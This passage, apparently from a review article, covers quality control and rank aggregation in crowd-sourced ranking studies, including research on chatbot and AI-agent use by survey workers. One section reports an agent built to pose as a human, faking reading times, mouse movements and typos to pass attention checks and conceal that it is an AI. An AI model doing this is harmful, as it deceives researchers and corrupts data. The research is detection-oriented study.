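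Suppose a worker gives a translation 72, its repeat 70 and its damaged copy 35. The score changes by 2 on the repeat and by 37 on the damaged copy. The researchers ran a statistical test for each worker to see whether damage reliably changed the scores more than repetition did. A worker who gives everything 70 fails because the scores never change, and one who clicks at random fails because the scores change a lot on repeats as well as damaged copies. A harsh worker who scores everything 20 points lower than other people can still pass, because the test compares workers only with themselves.

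The kind of damage also affects which workers the check catches. Replacing words leaves the length about the same, so a worker who scores by length alone would fail. That worker would have passed if the researchers had deleted sentences instead, because the damaged copy would have been shorter and received a lower score.

Only 42 of 225 workers passed the check in the text version and 48 of 242 in the audio version, or about one in five. The workers who passed still ranked the human translation last of ten in both versions. Ul Haq and colleagues relate this to earlier findings that crowd workers favour literal translations. A good human translation can lose points because it is phrased differently from the reference. The check used randomly replaced words, which are easy to spot, and didn't test the harder task of telling a free translation from an inaccurate one.

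Subtler damage would make the check harder, but careful workers might miss it as well. Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Help Me Write a Story*, asked 64 workers to assess feedback that language models had written on short stories. The workers had completed a tutorial and passed a quiz on three stories labelled by experts. The researchers had damaged many of the stories to test the models. When a model called a story perfect, workers agreed 58% of the time if the story was untouched, 42% if a sentence was missing, 33% if two sentences had been swapped, and 30% if the story had been translated into German and back ten times.

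These stories were probably harder than average, because the model had missed the damage too. But using a missing sentence as a hidden check would risk excluding people who had read the story properly.

A failed check can justify leaving out a worker's data without justifying a refusal to pay. Ul Haq and colleagues approved 47 of the 225 workers in the text version and 52 of the 242 in the audio version, and didn't pay for the submissions they rejected. Zhang and colleagues dropped 188 of their 200 workers but rejected nobody's work.

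### Reading-time limits

A minimum time per task catches people who answer faster than anyone could read. In *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?*, Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed MTurk workers a tweet with its pictures and asked how long the author would stay in the city. They required at least five seconds per task, which stops only the most blatant clicking through without reading.

Zhang and colleagues tried a much stricter minimum time on their 276 untested workers. They estimated how long each text would take to read at 130 words a minute and kept only workers who spent longer than that and had finished at least three tasks. This left 25 workers, but alpha hardly changed. Since 130 words a minute is about the pace of reading aloud, the limit probably excluded honest fast readers. It would also have let through anyone who left a task open in a browser tab. Karpinska and colleagues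 had found MTurk's own timer unreliable for a similar reason.

After every batch, Rashkin and colleagues calculated each worker's agreement with the others, median time per story and variation in time. They then graded the outliers' work by hand and had other people redo about 360 responses, roughly 6% of the total. Workers also had to write their own feedback on each story before they saw the model's, which encouraged them to read the story.

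### A complete protocol for rankings

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) combined several of these checks in a study with full rankings. Each of the 1,820 items had a source document and six summaries, five by language models and one by a person. The documents ranged from Chinese novels to EU laws in 24 languages. Workers gave each summary a score from 1 to 5 for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, and ranked all six from worst to best. The researchers shuffled the summaries for each worker and didn't reveal that a person had written one of them.

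They recruited workers on Prolific and required an approval rate of only 85%, plus an undergraduate education and strong language skills. The qualification test was the main filter. For each of the five datasets, a different expert with a doctorate judged 20 items. Candidates judged the same 20 items and passed only if their scores had a Pearson correlation of at least 0.65 with the expert's on all four scales. Pearson correlation measures whether two people's scores rise and fall together, so a candidate could be consistently harsher than the expert and still pass. Of 787 candidates, 167 (21%) passed.

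The test was long, with 20 items of six summaries each, which comes to 120 summaries and 480 scores before any ranking. If all 787 candidates finished, they made 15,740 item judgments, almost three times the 5,460 the study itself needed (1,820 items with three workers each). The average worker who passed then judged about 33 items in the study. A researcher with one small dataset would struggle to justify a test this long, though a company that reuses the same workers for years might not.

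Nobody could realistically pass such a test by clicking at random. But the test measures closeness to one expert, so it creates some agreement among the people who pass. If two workers each correlate with the expert at 0.65 and have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.65 × 0.65 ≈ 0.42. The procedure is legitimate, since the researchers set the requirement before the main study and workers then judged new items. However, the resulting agreement describes people who think somewhat like the expert, and it would probably be lower for readers in general.

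During the study, the researchers repeated 5% of the items to check whether workers were consistent. With about 33 items per worker, that is fewer than two repeats each, which can help estimate the consistency of the whole group but can't reliably identify an inconsistent individual. After every 20 completed items, the researchers calculated alpha and reminded workers to recalibrate if it was below 0.70. They excluded anyone whose correlation with the other workers fell below 0.60.

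The final alphas ranged from 0.70 to 0.84 across the four scales and five datasets. Liu and colleagues give no alpha for the ranking. Their account of the human evaluation also leaves out the alphas before workers were excluded, how many were excluded, and the results of the repeated items.

The missing figure matters because the main result comes from the rankings, in which the human summaries beat each model in 66–90% of comparisons. Two workers can give identical scores and still rank the summaries differently. Suppose both give summary A a 5 for faithfulness and a 3 for coherence, and summary B the reverse. A worker who cares most about accuracy will rank A first, while one who wants an easy read will rank B first. The study had a similar trade-off, since the human summaries scored higher than those by GPT and Claude on informativeness and faithfulness but lower on coherence.

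The test may also have affected the result by selecting workers who shared the experts' priorities. Several earlier studies found that people preferred model-written summaries, and Liu and colleagues think this is because those studies didn't ask about separate qualities. The selection of workers could also explain the difference, but probably not all of it, because five language models that acted as judges also preferred the human summaries, in 70–95% of comparisons. The researchers could check for this effect directly with data they already have, because the 620 candidates who failed were also supposed to rank the 20 test items. Their rankings could show whether people outside the selected group preferred the human summaries too.

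### Removing workers for disagreeing

If researchers exclude workers whose rankings correlate poorly with the others', agreement among the rest will rise even if everyone did the task properly. Attention checks and damaged texts don't have this problem.

Suppose ten careful workers compare two answers to each of 20 questions. In each pair, one answer is more accurate and the other is easier to read. Seven workers always prefer the accurate answer and three always prefer the readable one. If each type of answer appears on the left half the time, alpha is 0.07. It rises to 0.23 if one of the three dissenters is removed, 0.50 if two are removed, and 1 if all three are removed. A researcher who wants an alpha of at least 0.6 therefore has to remove all three, and can then report perfect agreement and a unanimous win for the accurate answers, even though three of the original ten workers preferred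 the readable ones.

Something similar happened when Zhang and colleagues filtered their 276 untested workers after collecting their answers. They used Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation (MACE), a statistical model that estimates each worker's competence from the pattern of all the workers' answers, and gradually raised the minimum competence score.

| Minimum competence score | Workers kept | Tasks still covered | Average workers per task | Alpha |
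|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 30 of 30 | 20 | 0.080 |
| 0.5 | 19.2% | 30 of 30 | 2.4 | 0.380 |
| 0.6 | 15.9% | 27 of 30 | 1.9 | 0.472 |
| 0.7 | 7.6% | 18 of 30 | 1.2 | 0.754 |

With the strictest filter, alpha was higher than for the eight workers who had passed the tests. But 12 of the 30 tasks had no judgments left, and few of the others could have had more than two or three workers to compare. The correlation between the judgments of the workers selected by MACE and those of the experts was 0.10, with an interval from −0.56 to 0.69. The filter clearly increased agreement among workers, but there is no sign that it selected those whose judgments were right.

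Yu and colleagues went further and set a target for alpha. Five workers labelled each tweet according to whether its author would stay in the city for less than a day, for up to 30 days or for longer. For each batch, the researchers calculated each worker's MACE score, deleted all the labels from the lowest-scoring worker and recalculated alpha. They repeated this until alpha reached at least 0.6. The final alpha averaged 0.68.

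The procedure only stopped when alpha reached 0.6, so the average could not be lower than that, and the reported 0.68 is weak evidence of how well the original workers agreed. Yu and colleagues attribute the discarded labels, about 30% of the total, to failed sanity checks or random clicking. After filtering and adjudication, each tweet had an average of 2.5 labels left. Their description of the procedure doesn't give the starting alpha, so readers can't tell whether it removed a few obvious clickers or a large group with a different interpretation.

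Yu and colleagues also collected labels from language models and compared them with the filtered human labels. The two sets matched on only 36% of tweets, below the 46% or so expected by chance given how often the humans and the models used each label.

This doesn't show who was wrong, and the researchers found mistakes on both sides. One common mistake was to estimate how long the author would stay at a particular place, such as a church, instead of in the city. If most workers misread the question in the same way, a worker who read it correctly would look like an outlier, and the procedure could delete the correct answers first. The data can't show how often this happened, and a high alpha after filtering doesn't rule it out.

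Automatically removing workers who disagree is even harder to justify for preference rankings than for the tweet question. The tweet question has a true answer, even if nobody recorded it, whereas a worker who disagrees in a preference ranking may not have made a mistake.

### Setting the rules in advance

Researchers can avoid most of this problem by deciding before the study to exclude workers only on grounds that don't depend on the result. Suitable grounds include ignoring an attention check, scoring damaged texts as highly as intact ones, and answering impossibly fast. Disagreeing with other workers isn't a suitable ground for exclusion, though it can be a reason to inspect someone's work by hand, as Rashkin and colleagues did. They also reported low agreement on whether a story was already good enough (alpha of 0.15), which they attributed to the subjectivity of the question. Alpha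 was 0.95 on whether feedback was positive or suggested changes.

Researchers should also report agreement before and after exclusions. Zhang and colleagues did this for their attention check, and agreement rose from 0.25 to 0.41. The rise is convincing because they excluded people for missing an instruction and had no target to reach.

Schmidt and colleagues took more precautions than most, with good reason. They worked at Cohere, which makes search-ranking systems, and were comparing their own new metric for such systems with the standard one. A separate team recruited 46 contractors, checked their work and handled all contact with them. This team could exclude people only on grounds that involved neither metric. Giving credit to the off-topic document was one such ground. Both metrics treated that document as irrelevant, so discarding the grades of someone who gave it credit couldn't favour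 either metric.

The researchers could still exclude people for low agreement with others, so the procedure wasn't completely free of the problem. But they excluded only one person, and restoring that person's 14 reviews moved the main result, the share of deciding cases in which people's judgments supported the new metric, from 72.4% to 72.3%. They also reported an alpha of 0.571 for individual grades and said this was below the usual standard for reliable data. To reach a target of 0.6, they would have had to remove more people.

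Checks that ignore agreement are especially important when the aim is to record how preferences differ. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in five countries for a dataset called Community Alignment. The researchers trained every participant and used attention tests. Participants also explained their choices in writing for 44% of the comparisons, and human reviewers audited these explanations. A reviewer can check whether an explanation fits the chosen response without sharing the preference. This kind of work is expensive, as participants earned between $28 and $90 an hour depending on their country and education. Reviewers also can't easily tell whether a participant wrote the explanation or had a chatbot write it.

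## Are the judgments still the workers' own?

A worker can pass a qualification test honestly and then have a chatbot rank the real items. Hidden checks would probably miss this, because a chatbot can spot an off-topic answer or a garbled translation about as easily as a careful reader. Studies from 2025 suggest that roughly one in ten people on Prolific got AI help with written answers. There appears to be no comparable figure for rankings, where copying leaves much less evidence.

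Workers can submit judgments that are not their own in three ways. They may ask a chatbot which text is better. They may use a script, a simple program that fills in forms without interpreting them, to click at random. Or they may have an AI agent, a language model that can operate a web browser, read the items, rank them and submit the work while they do something else. Scripts add random error, and ordinary checks catch most of them. Chatbots and agents add a model's choices, which tend to be sensible and consistent, so they can make a dataset look better than it is.

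### How many people ask a chatbot?

The best-known early estimate of AI use by crowd workers comes from Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*. In July 2023 they asked 168 Prolific workers to summarise medical abstracts and gave no instructions about AI. They used a classifier trained to tell AI summaries from ones that people wrote before ChatGPT, and estimated that 33–35% of the workers' summaries were AI-written. The classifier labelled 55% of summaries as AI-written when the worker had copied text from the page, compared with 9% when the worker hadn't. It had no access to the copying data, so this difference is decent evidence that it worked. Two of the six authors were Prolific employees, but a finding that a third of Prolific's workers used AI doesn't make the company look good.

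Estimates from 2025 are lower. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* compared the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants, recorded between May and July, with the text they submitted. About 9% submitted answers they apparently hadn't typed, despite measures to deter this. These participants scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others. They were also more than twice as likely to share a location with another participant, so some may have been one person using several accounts.

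*A Penny for Your Prompts* flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk, mostly because of how they copied and pasted text. It flagged those who copied a passage from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, those who pasted something for every open question, and those who admitted using AI. The Prolific figure is 4 people out of 50, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 19%. The MTurk figure is far too high to be due to sampling error, but 40.8% of the MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific, so the 49 MTurk accounts may have belonged to considerably fewer than 49 people.

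The 2023 study asked workers to summarise medical abstracts, which is tedious for a person and easy for a chatbot. The later studies used other tasks and a stricter standard of evidence, so the drop from a third in 2023 to about 9% in 2025 doesn't show that workers gave up chatbots.

### Can agents do the work, and do they?

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that completes surveys as an invented person with a given age, income and education. The agent simulates reading times and mouse movements, and types its answers with plausible typos. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. One question had instructions for humans to type 17 and for language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the agent typed 17 every time.

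This finding shows that passing an attention check is no longer good evidence that a participant is human, but it doesn't show how many participants are agents. The agent ran on Westwood's own surveys, where it didn't need an account, and Westwood acknowledges that nobody has precisely measured how common such fraud is. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent on a real platform must also keep up a credible identity and history while the platform looks for unusual patterns. That is a fair objection when accounts are fully automated, but it is weaker when a verified worker opens a study and lets an agent finish it, which Rothschild and colleagues treat as a separate and easier case.

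To measure prevalence, researchers have to test real participants. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* reports a preregistered study of 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. An automated check detected agents in 11–16% of responses on MTurk and in 1% or less on each of the other platforms. Even the responses flagged on MTurk looked more like the work of old-fashioned scripts than of AI. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, they were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas three chatbots the researchers ran through the survey beat humans on nearly every measure.

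Prolific funded this study and built the detector. Gordon, the lead author, and one other author work for Prolific, and a third used to advise the company. Gordon also helped write the 2023 study and the reply to Westwood. The academic authors told Retraction Watch that Prolific didn't pay them. These ties don't make the result wrong, but a low rate on Prolific and a high one on MTurk suited Prolific, which competes with MTurk.

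In a pilot, the detector flagged all 125 surveys completed by agents and none of the 124 completed by humans. With only 124 human surveys, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.4%, so the detections outside MTurk could all be false alarms. More seriously, the detector may not catch agents designed to evade it. The pilot used four commercial chatbots and one agent made by Prolific, and outside researchers can't test the detector because Prolific hasn't released it. Rothschild and colleagues make a similar complaint about Westwood, who has withheld the agent's code.

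Another 2026 study, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found higher rates. Between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed its AI tests, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* gives the rates as 6% on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch and 40% on MTurk. If the tests caught every agent and wrongly flagged 2.4% of humans online too, agents would make up about 4%, 8% and 39% of participants. These shares would be lower if people fail the tests more often when unsupervised than in a laboratory, which seems likely.

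Researchers have also mistaken people for bots. Litman, a cofounder of CloudResearch, and colleagues investigated suspicious MTurk accounts between 2018 and 2023. They showed the account holders pictures of objects such as an eggplant, and 96% gave Indian English names such as "brinjal", which bots wouldn't be expected to do. The researchers then held video interviews and met people who spoke little English and wanted the money. Odd response times aren't reliable evidence of bots either. Researchers who had used response times to suggest that there were bots in their Prolific data concede in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* that those patterns couldn't establish that bots were present.

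### What researchers noticed and did

In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 100 of the 155 researchers had collected written answers from crowds, and 44 of those had noticed AI use. The share was 60% among researchers with more than five years' experience, which suggests that some of the others had missed it. (Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in this survey.)

The most common clues were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion, each mentioned by 63.6% of the 44. But speed may be a poor clue to chatbot use. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, suspected AI users took a median of 607 seconds, compared with 372 for everyone else, perhaps because copying questions into another window takes time. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

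Of the 44 researchers, 41 had expected AI use, and 31 of those had taken precautions, usually a warning or attention checks. Half of the ten who took none didn't know what to do. After finding AI answers, 56.8% of the 44 excluded them and 13.6% kept them without special treatment. Some also punished the workers, with 38.6% rejecting submissions and the same share blocking people. These penalties are harsh when the evidence is a writing style, because a rejection lowers a worker's approval rate.

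### What prevention costs

Veselovsky and colleagues ran the main experiment on prevention in July 2023, with 720 Prolific workers. They varied whether they asked workers not to use AI and whether they made it harder to use, either by showing the abstract as an image or by disabling copy and paste. With neither measure, the estimated AI share was 27.6%. Asking workers only to use their own words had little effect. A direct request not to use AI lowered the share to 24.0%, and adding either obstacle to that request lowered it to about 16%.

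The direct request also seemed to make the remaining human summaries worse, as they kept 6.2% fewer of the abstract's important keywords. But some of that drop may be due to the classifier mistaking AI summaries for human ones. AI summaries kept more keywords, so if the request removed some of the misclassified ones, the average would fall even if people wrote just as well.

Obstacles can do more harm. *A Penny for Your Prompts* disabled copy and paste for 51 MTurk workers and estimated that at least 27.5% still used AI. In addition, 29.4% of the responses were useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question, apparently because workers had lost the easy way to produce a good answer. On Prolific, the share of people flagged for AI use was 8% without a request to promise not to use it and 0% with one. With 50 people in each group, that difference could easily be chance, but the request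 takes almost no effort.

Asking for no AI also stops some commercial agents. In February 2026 the same researchers told three browser agents to fill in the survey, using several different prompts. Claude completed 17 of 30 runs of the ordinary survey and none of the 30 runs that included a request not to use AI. Perplexity's agent completed 21 of 30 without the request and 7 of 30 with it, and Gemini completed none of either. When Claude and Perplexity finished a survey that asked whether they were AI, they nearly always said yes. Westwood's agent shows that a different prompt can produce the opposite behaviour, so these methods work best against workers who haven't tried hard to cheat.

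### What copying does to rankings

Most of these clues disappear when the answer is a few clicks, because a ranking has no writing style and leaves no pasted text to detect. Banning copying or showing the texts as images wouldn't prevent AI use, because a worker can photograph the screen, ask a chatbot that reads images for the order, and enter it by hand. Researchers can still see when a worker switches browser tabs, but people do that for many reasons, and it was an unreliable sign of AI use in *A Penny for Your Prompts*.

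People who use AI to write may not use it to rank, since clicking is already quick. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, only 67.4% of suspected AI users passed a multiple-choice comprehension question, compared with 90.9% of the others, although all three chatbots the researchers tried got it right. The researchers suspect that these people used AI for the writing and then clicked carelessly. But workers may still use a chatbot to rank four long answers, because it saves them the reading, which is the slow part.

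If workers do copy, their errors are no longer independent. Suppose five workers compare two answers, and each has a 70% chance of choosing the one that most readers would prefer. If they judge independently, the majority is right 84% of the time, and any two workers agree 58% of the time. Now suppose three of them copy the same chatbot, which is also right 70% of the time. The chatbot's choice always wins, so the majority is right only 70% of the time. But because the three copiers always agree with one another, average agreement between pairs of workers rises to 71%, which makes the less accurate result look more reliable.

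The damage depends heavily on how common copying is. A single copier among the five does no harm in this example, because the copier's judgment is still independent of the other four. If 9% of workers copied, only about 7% of items would have two or more copiers. If 83.7% copied, as the MTurk figure for written answers might suggest, copiers would be the majority on 97% of items.

If the chatbot were more accurate, say right 90% of the time, workers who copied its answers would make the majority more accurate, but the researcher could have asked the chatbot directly instead of paying them. Copying would also defeat the purpose of a study of what people prefer, especially if a company uses the rankings to train a similar model.

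Workers who copy from different chatbots are not fully independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, particularly if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of Claude Sonnet and Gemini, compared with 0.41 between those of a model and a group of three people.

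Shi and colleagues also measured how seeing a model's suggestions first affects people's judgments. They recruited 416 people from Prolific for tasks that included 800 pairwise preferences. Some participants worked alone, while others saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short justification. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, the groups working alone were right 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% for the groups with suggestions. Overall accuracy barely changed (62.5% and 61.7%), because people with suggestions did better where Sonnet was right. The researchers didn't record whether they had assigned people to the conditions at random, so some of the gap could reflect who took part. Participants were also shown the suggestions, whereas a crowdworker would have to seek them out. Still, the study provides some of the closest evidence on how AI help affects preference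 judgments, and it suggests that people who consult a model lose many of the disagreements with it that made their judgments useful.

### Detecting copied rankings

Checking whether workers agree with each other won't reliably expose one who copies a model's answers, and may make that worker look more reliable. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 Prolific workers assessed 900 chatbot responses. The average worker's alpha with the mean score of the other workers was 0.320, while OpenAI's o3 model had an alpha of 0.583 with the mean human score. A worker who submitted o3's scores would therefore have looked more reliable than most honest workers. Repeating items to test a worker's consistency doesn't help much either, since *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports that repeated runs of one model gave highly consistent labels even at a setting meant to vary them.

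Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose a better test in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. The researcher has a chatbot judge the same items, then groups the items by the chatbot's answer. Within each group, the researcher calculates how often each worker's answer matches another worker's on the same item, then subtracts how often the two workers' answers match on different items.

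For example, suppose that on the pairs where the chatbot chose text A, honest workers choose B 30% of the time, usually on the same pairs, so that two honest workers agree 80% of the time. Their answers on two different pairs would match 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, which gives a score of 0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22. Two copiers always choose A, so their answers match 100% of the time whether the pairs are the same or different, and their score is 0. The method rewards workers for agreement that the chatbot's answer doesn't explain.

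Zhang and colleagues tested this on 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers by Prolific workers. They replaced some workers with simulated cheats who copied GPT-4, clicked at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. They calculated the chance that a real worker would score higher than a cheat, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Plain agreement averaged 0.65 and fell to 0.40 or below in the worst tenth of the simulations, so it sometimes ranked the cheats above the real workers. The new method averaged 0.85 and stayed above 0.77 in nine out of ten simulations.

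These results are probably optimistic for real studies. The simulated copiers and the researcher both used GPT-4, and the method works less well if workers use a different model. A worker who reads the texts and then blends in the chatbot's opinion can also go undetected. Some real workers scored below the average cheat, so a low score justifies checking someone's work but not withholding their pay. Asking workers to type a reason for their judgment on a few items would also give the researcher keystrokes to check.

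Zhang and colleagues simulated the cheating, so their study doesn't measure how many people copy. Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026) have registered a trial, *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, that may help measure this. They plan to recruit about 4,000 people, mostly from Prolific, for tasks that include data labelling and writing. The trial varies base pay, bonuses, technical obstacles and penalties for using AI, and is due to finish at the end of December 2026.

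## How should several workers' rankings be combined?

Even careful workers rank the same texts differently, so the researcher has to combine their rankings into one. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, call aggregation the default way to get reliable data from a crowd, since an average is more reliable than a single judgment. When every worker ranks every text, averaging each text's positions does about as well as most of the more complicated methods. Other methods are worth the trouble when workers see only some of the texts, or when many workers rank poorly and each has judged a lot of items.

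### The mean rank

The mean rank of a text is the average of the positions workers gave it. Suppose three workers rank texts A, B, C and D, and then a fourth worker joins them.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Worker 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Worker 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| **Mean of three** | 1.33 | 2 | 2.67 | 4 |
| Worker 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Mean of four** | 2 | 2.25 | 2.5 | 3.25 |

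Worker 4 may have unusual taste, or may have thought that 1 meant worst. Workers can easily make that mistake because some studies give the best item a 1 and others give it the highest number. Liu and colleagues, for example, had workers give the best of six summaries a 6.

The order stays A, B, C, D with the fourth worker included, but A's lead over B shrinks from 0.67 to 0.25. If a fifth worker also gave the reversed ranking, 4-3-2-1, A, B and C would tie at a mean rank of 2.4, and D would have 2.8.

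Averaging ranks gives the same order as the Borda count, a method from voting theory. With m texts, a text in position p gets m − p points, so first place out of four earns 3 points and last place earns none. The first three workers give A 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 points, B 6, C 4 and D 0. The two orders always match because a text's total from k workers is k × (m − mean rank), which for A is 3 × (4 − 1.33) = 8.

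A text's points also count its wins. A worker who ranks A first has preferred it to three other texts, so A gets three points. The mean rank therefore summarizes pairwise preferences and counts every win equally, whichever text loses.

### When the mean rank overrules the majority

A well-known drawback of counting every win equally is that removing one text can change the order of two others. Suppose three workers rank three texts A, B, C and two workers rank them B, C, A. The mean rank of A is (3 × 1 + 2 × 3)/5 = 1.8, and that of B is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1)/5 = 1.6. B comes first, although three of the five workers prefer A to B. If the researcher removes C, which nobody put first, the mean ranks become 1.4 for A and 1.6 for B, and A comes first.

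One can defend the original result on the grounds that B may be the better compromise. The two workers who prefer B also rank A below C, which suggests that they dislike A quite a lot, whereas the other three rank B right behind A. But this defense relies on inferring strength of preference from positions, which depend on which texts the researcher happened to include.

In a comparison of systems, a developer could therefore help a system by entering weaker versions of it. Workers who prefer the system to its rival will tend to rank the weaker versions between the two, which pushes the rival down, while workers who prefer the rival will rank them at the bottom, where they do not hurt the original. Researchers can reduce this risk by fixing the list of systems in advance and reporting how the top two did against each other.

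The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that any rule for combining rankings of three or more options must sometimes let a third option affect the order of two others, unless the rule violates a more basic requirement, for instance by letting one voter decide the whole ranking.

### Majority votes and win rates

An alternative is to compare the texts in pairs and find which one in each pair most workers preferred. In the example with five workers, A beats both B and C by three to two, and B beats C by five to none, so the order is A, B, C.

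Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each worker is consistent. Suppose three workers rank three texts A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the group has no favourite. All three texts have a mean rank of 2, which correctly reflects this.

A researcher can still use majority votes to rank the texts by their pairwise wins minus losses, a method called Copeland ranking. This method ignores the margin of each vote (*Joint Consistency*, 2026), so a text that wins a pair by 51 votes to 49 gets the same credit as one that wins by 100 to 0.

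Win rates show the size of each majority. The win rate of A over B is the share of judgments that ranked A higher, with a tie counting as half a win for each. In the four-text example, the first three workers' rankings give A win rates of 0.67 over B, 1 over C and 1 over D. These add up to 2.67, which is 4 minus A's mean rank. The mean ranks can therefore be calculated from a table of win rates, which also shows how each pair of texts compared.

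When there are many items, the order of comparing and averaging affects the result. Liu and colleagues compared the two summaries' positions within each human worker's ranking, then averaged over workers and items. With language models as judges, they first averaged the judges' positions on each item, then checked which summary had the better average. The second procedure makes a lead look larger. If each of four judges independently preferred the human summary 70% of the time, the first procedure would give a win rate of 0.70. A majority vote among the four on each item, which works much like averaging their positions, would give 0.78.

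The human summaries won somewhat more often when the models judged them than when the workers did. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models applied the criteria more uniformly, but the different arithmetic could account for at least some of the gap.

### Kemeny's rule

Kemeny's rule picks the order that disagrees least with the workers' rankings. For every possible order, the researcher counts the pairs of texts that each worker ranked the other way round, then picks the order with the lowest total across all workers.

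In the example with five workers, the order A-B-C matches three workers exactly and disagrees with the other two on two pairs each, for a total of 4. B-A-C disagrees with every worker on one pair, for a total of 5. B-C-A has a total of 6, and the remaining orders have higher totals. Kemeny's rule therefore picks A-B-C, the majority's order. It always picks the order given by the majority votes when they are consistent. When they form a cycle, it picks an order that contradicts the smallest possible majorities.

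Kemeny's rule can also give several equally good orders. With all four workers in the four-text example, A and B tie two to two, and so do B and C. The orders A-B-C-D, B-A-C-D and A-C-B-D each have eight disagreements, so they tie under Kemeny's rule. The mean rank breaks this tie because it also reflects A's three-to-one win over C.

*Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* (2022) objects that Kemeny rankings are hard to compute and hard for outsiders to check. This matters for long lists, such as all the applicants to a university. Six summaries have only 720 possible orders, which a computer can check instantly, but 21 systems have about 5 × 10¹⁹. *What are the best systems?* (2022) instead ranks language systems with the Borda count, partly because a Borda ranking's total disagreement is never more than five times the minimum. In the example with five workers, the Borda ranking's total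 disagreement was 5 and the minimum was 4.

Kemeny's rule has a theoretical justification if there is a true order and every worker gets each pair right with the same probability, above one half. Mao, Procaccia and Chen (2013) explain in *Better Human Computation Through Principled Voting* that the Kemeny ranking is then the most likely true order. However, if that probability is only just above one half, the Borda count is the rule most likely to find the best text. It is also unrealistic to assume the same probability for every pair, since workers are more likely to confuse two similar texts than a good one and a terrible one.

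### Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce

The Bradley–Terry model combines workers' rankings by giving each text a positive number called its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, the probability that a worker prefers A is a/(a + b). With strengths of 6 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, workers prefer A to B 75% of the time, B to C 67% of the time and A to C 86% of the time. A computer finds the strengths that make the workers' actual choices most probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward function is usually trained to predict the logarithm of a text's strength.

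The model assumes that all workers share one scale of quality. If the odds are 3 to 1 for A over B and 2 to 1 for B over C, they must be 6 to 1 for A over C. If workers instead split evenly between A and C, perhaps because A is the most accurate text and C is the funniest, the model can't fit all three pairs, and its estimated strengths will get each one slightly wrong. The model also treats every choice as independent, although the six pairs in a ranking of four texts come from one person.

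When every worker ranks every text, the Bradley–Terry order is the same as the mean-rank order. In the best-fitting model, each text's expected number of wins equals its observed number. Since workers have compared every pair equally often, a text with more wins must have a higher strength. In the example with five workers, B has seven wins, A six and C two, so Bradley–Terry puts B first even though a majority of workers prefer A.

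The Bradley–Terry model is more useful when workers have compared only some of the pairs, because it gives a text more credit for beating strong opponents than for beating weak ones. *Identifying Terms and Conditions Important to Consumers using Crowdsourcing* (2021) used the model because it can produce a full ranking from relatively few comparisons.

The comparisons have to connect the texts through both wins and losses. In the four-text example, D loses all nine of its comparisons with the first three workers. The fit keeps improving as D's strength approaches zero, so no value fits best. In *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013) describe a simple remedy, adding an imaginary text that every real text beats once and loses to once.

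The Plackett–Luce model extends the idea to whole rankings, and Bradley–Terry is its special case for two texts at a time. It assumes that a worker picks the best text, then the best of those left, and so on. If texts A, B and C have strengths of 6, 2 and 1, the probability of the ranking A-B-C is 6/(6 + 2 + 1) × 2/(2 + 1) = 0.44. *Randomized Kaczmarz for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2016) derives the same model by assuming that each worker perceives each text's true value plus a random error that follows the bell-like Gumbel distribution. The older Thurstone model uses the normal distribution instead.

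Plackett–Luce assumes that the odds of a worker ranking one text above another don't depend on which other texts are shown. If workers are evenly split between A and B and the researcher adds a near copy of B, the model predicts that A's share of first places will fall from a half to a third. But the copy would probably take first places from B and leave A with about half.

Plackett–Luce also ranks B first in the example with five workers, with fitted strengths of 0.53 for B, 0.32 for A and 0.15 for C. The two models and the mean rank all pick B, while majority voting and Kemeny's rule pick A. More advanced mathematics can't settle which method to use, because the choice depends on whether the researcher wants to find the text that wins head to head or the one that does best against the whole field.

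### Giving better workers more weight

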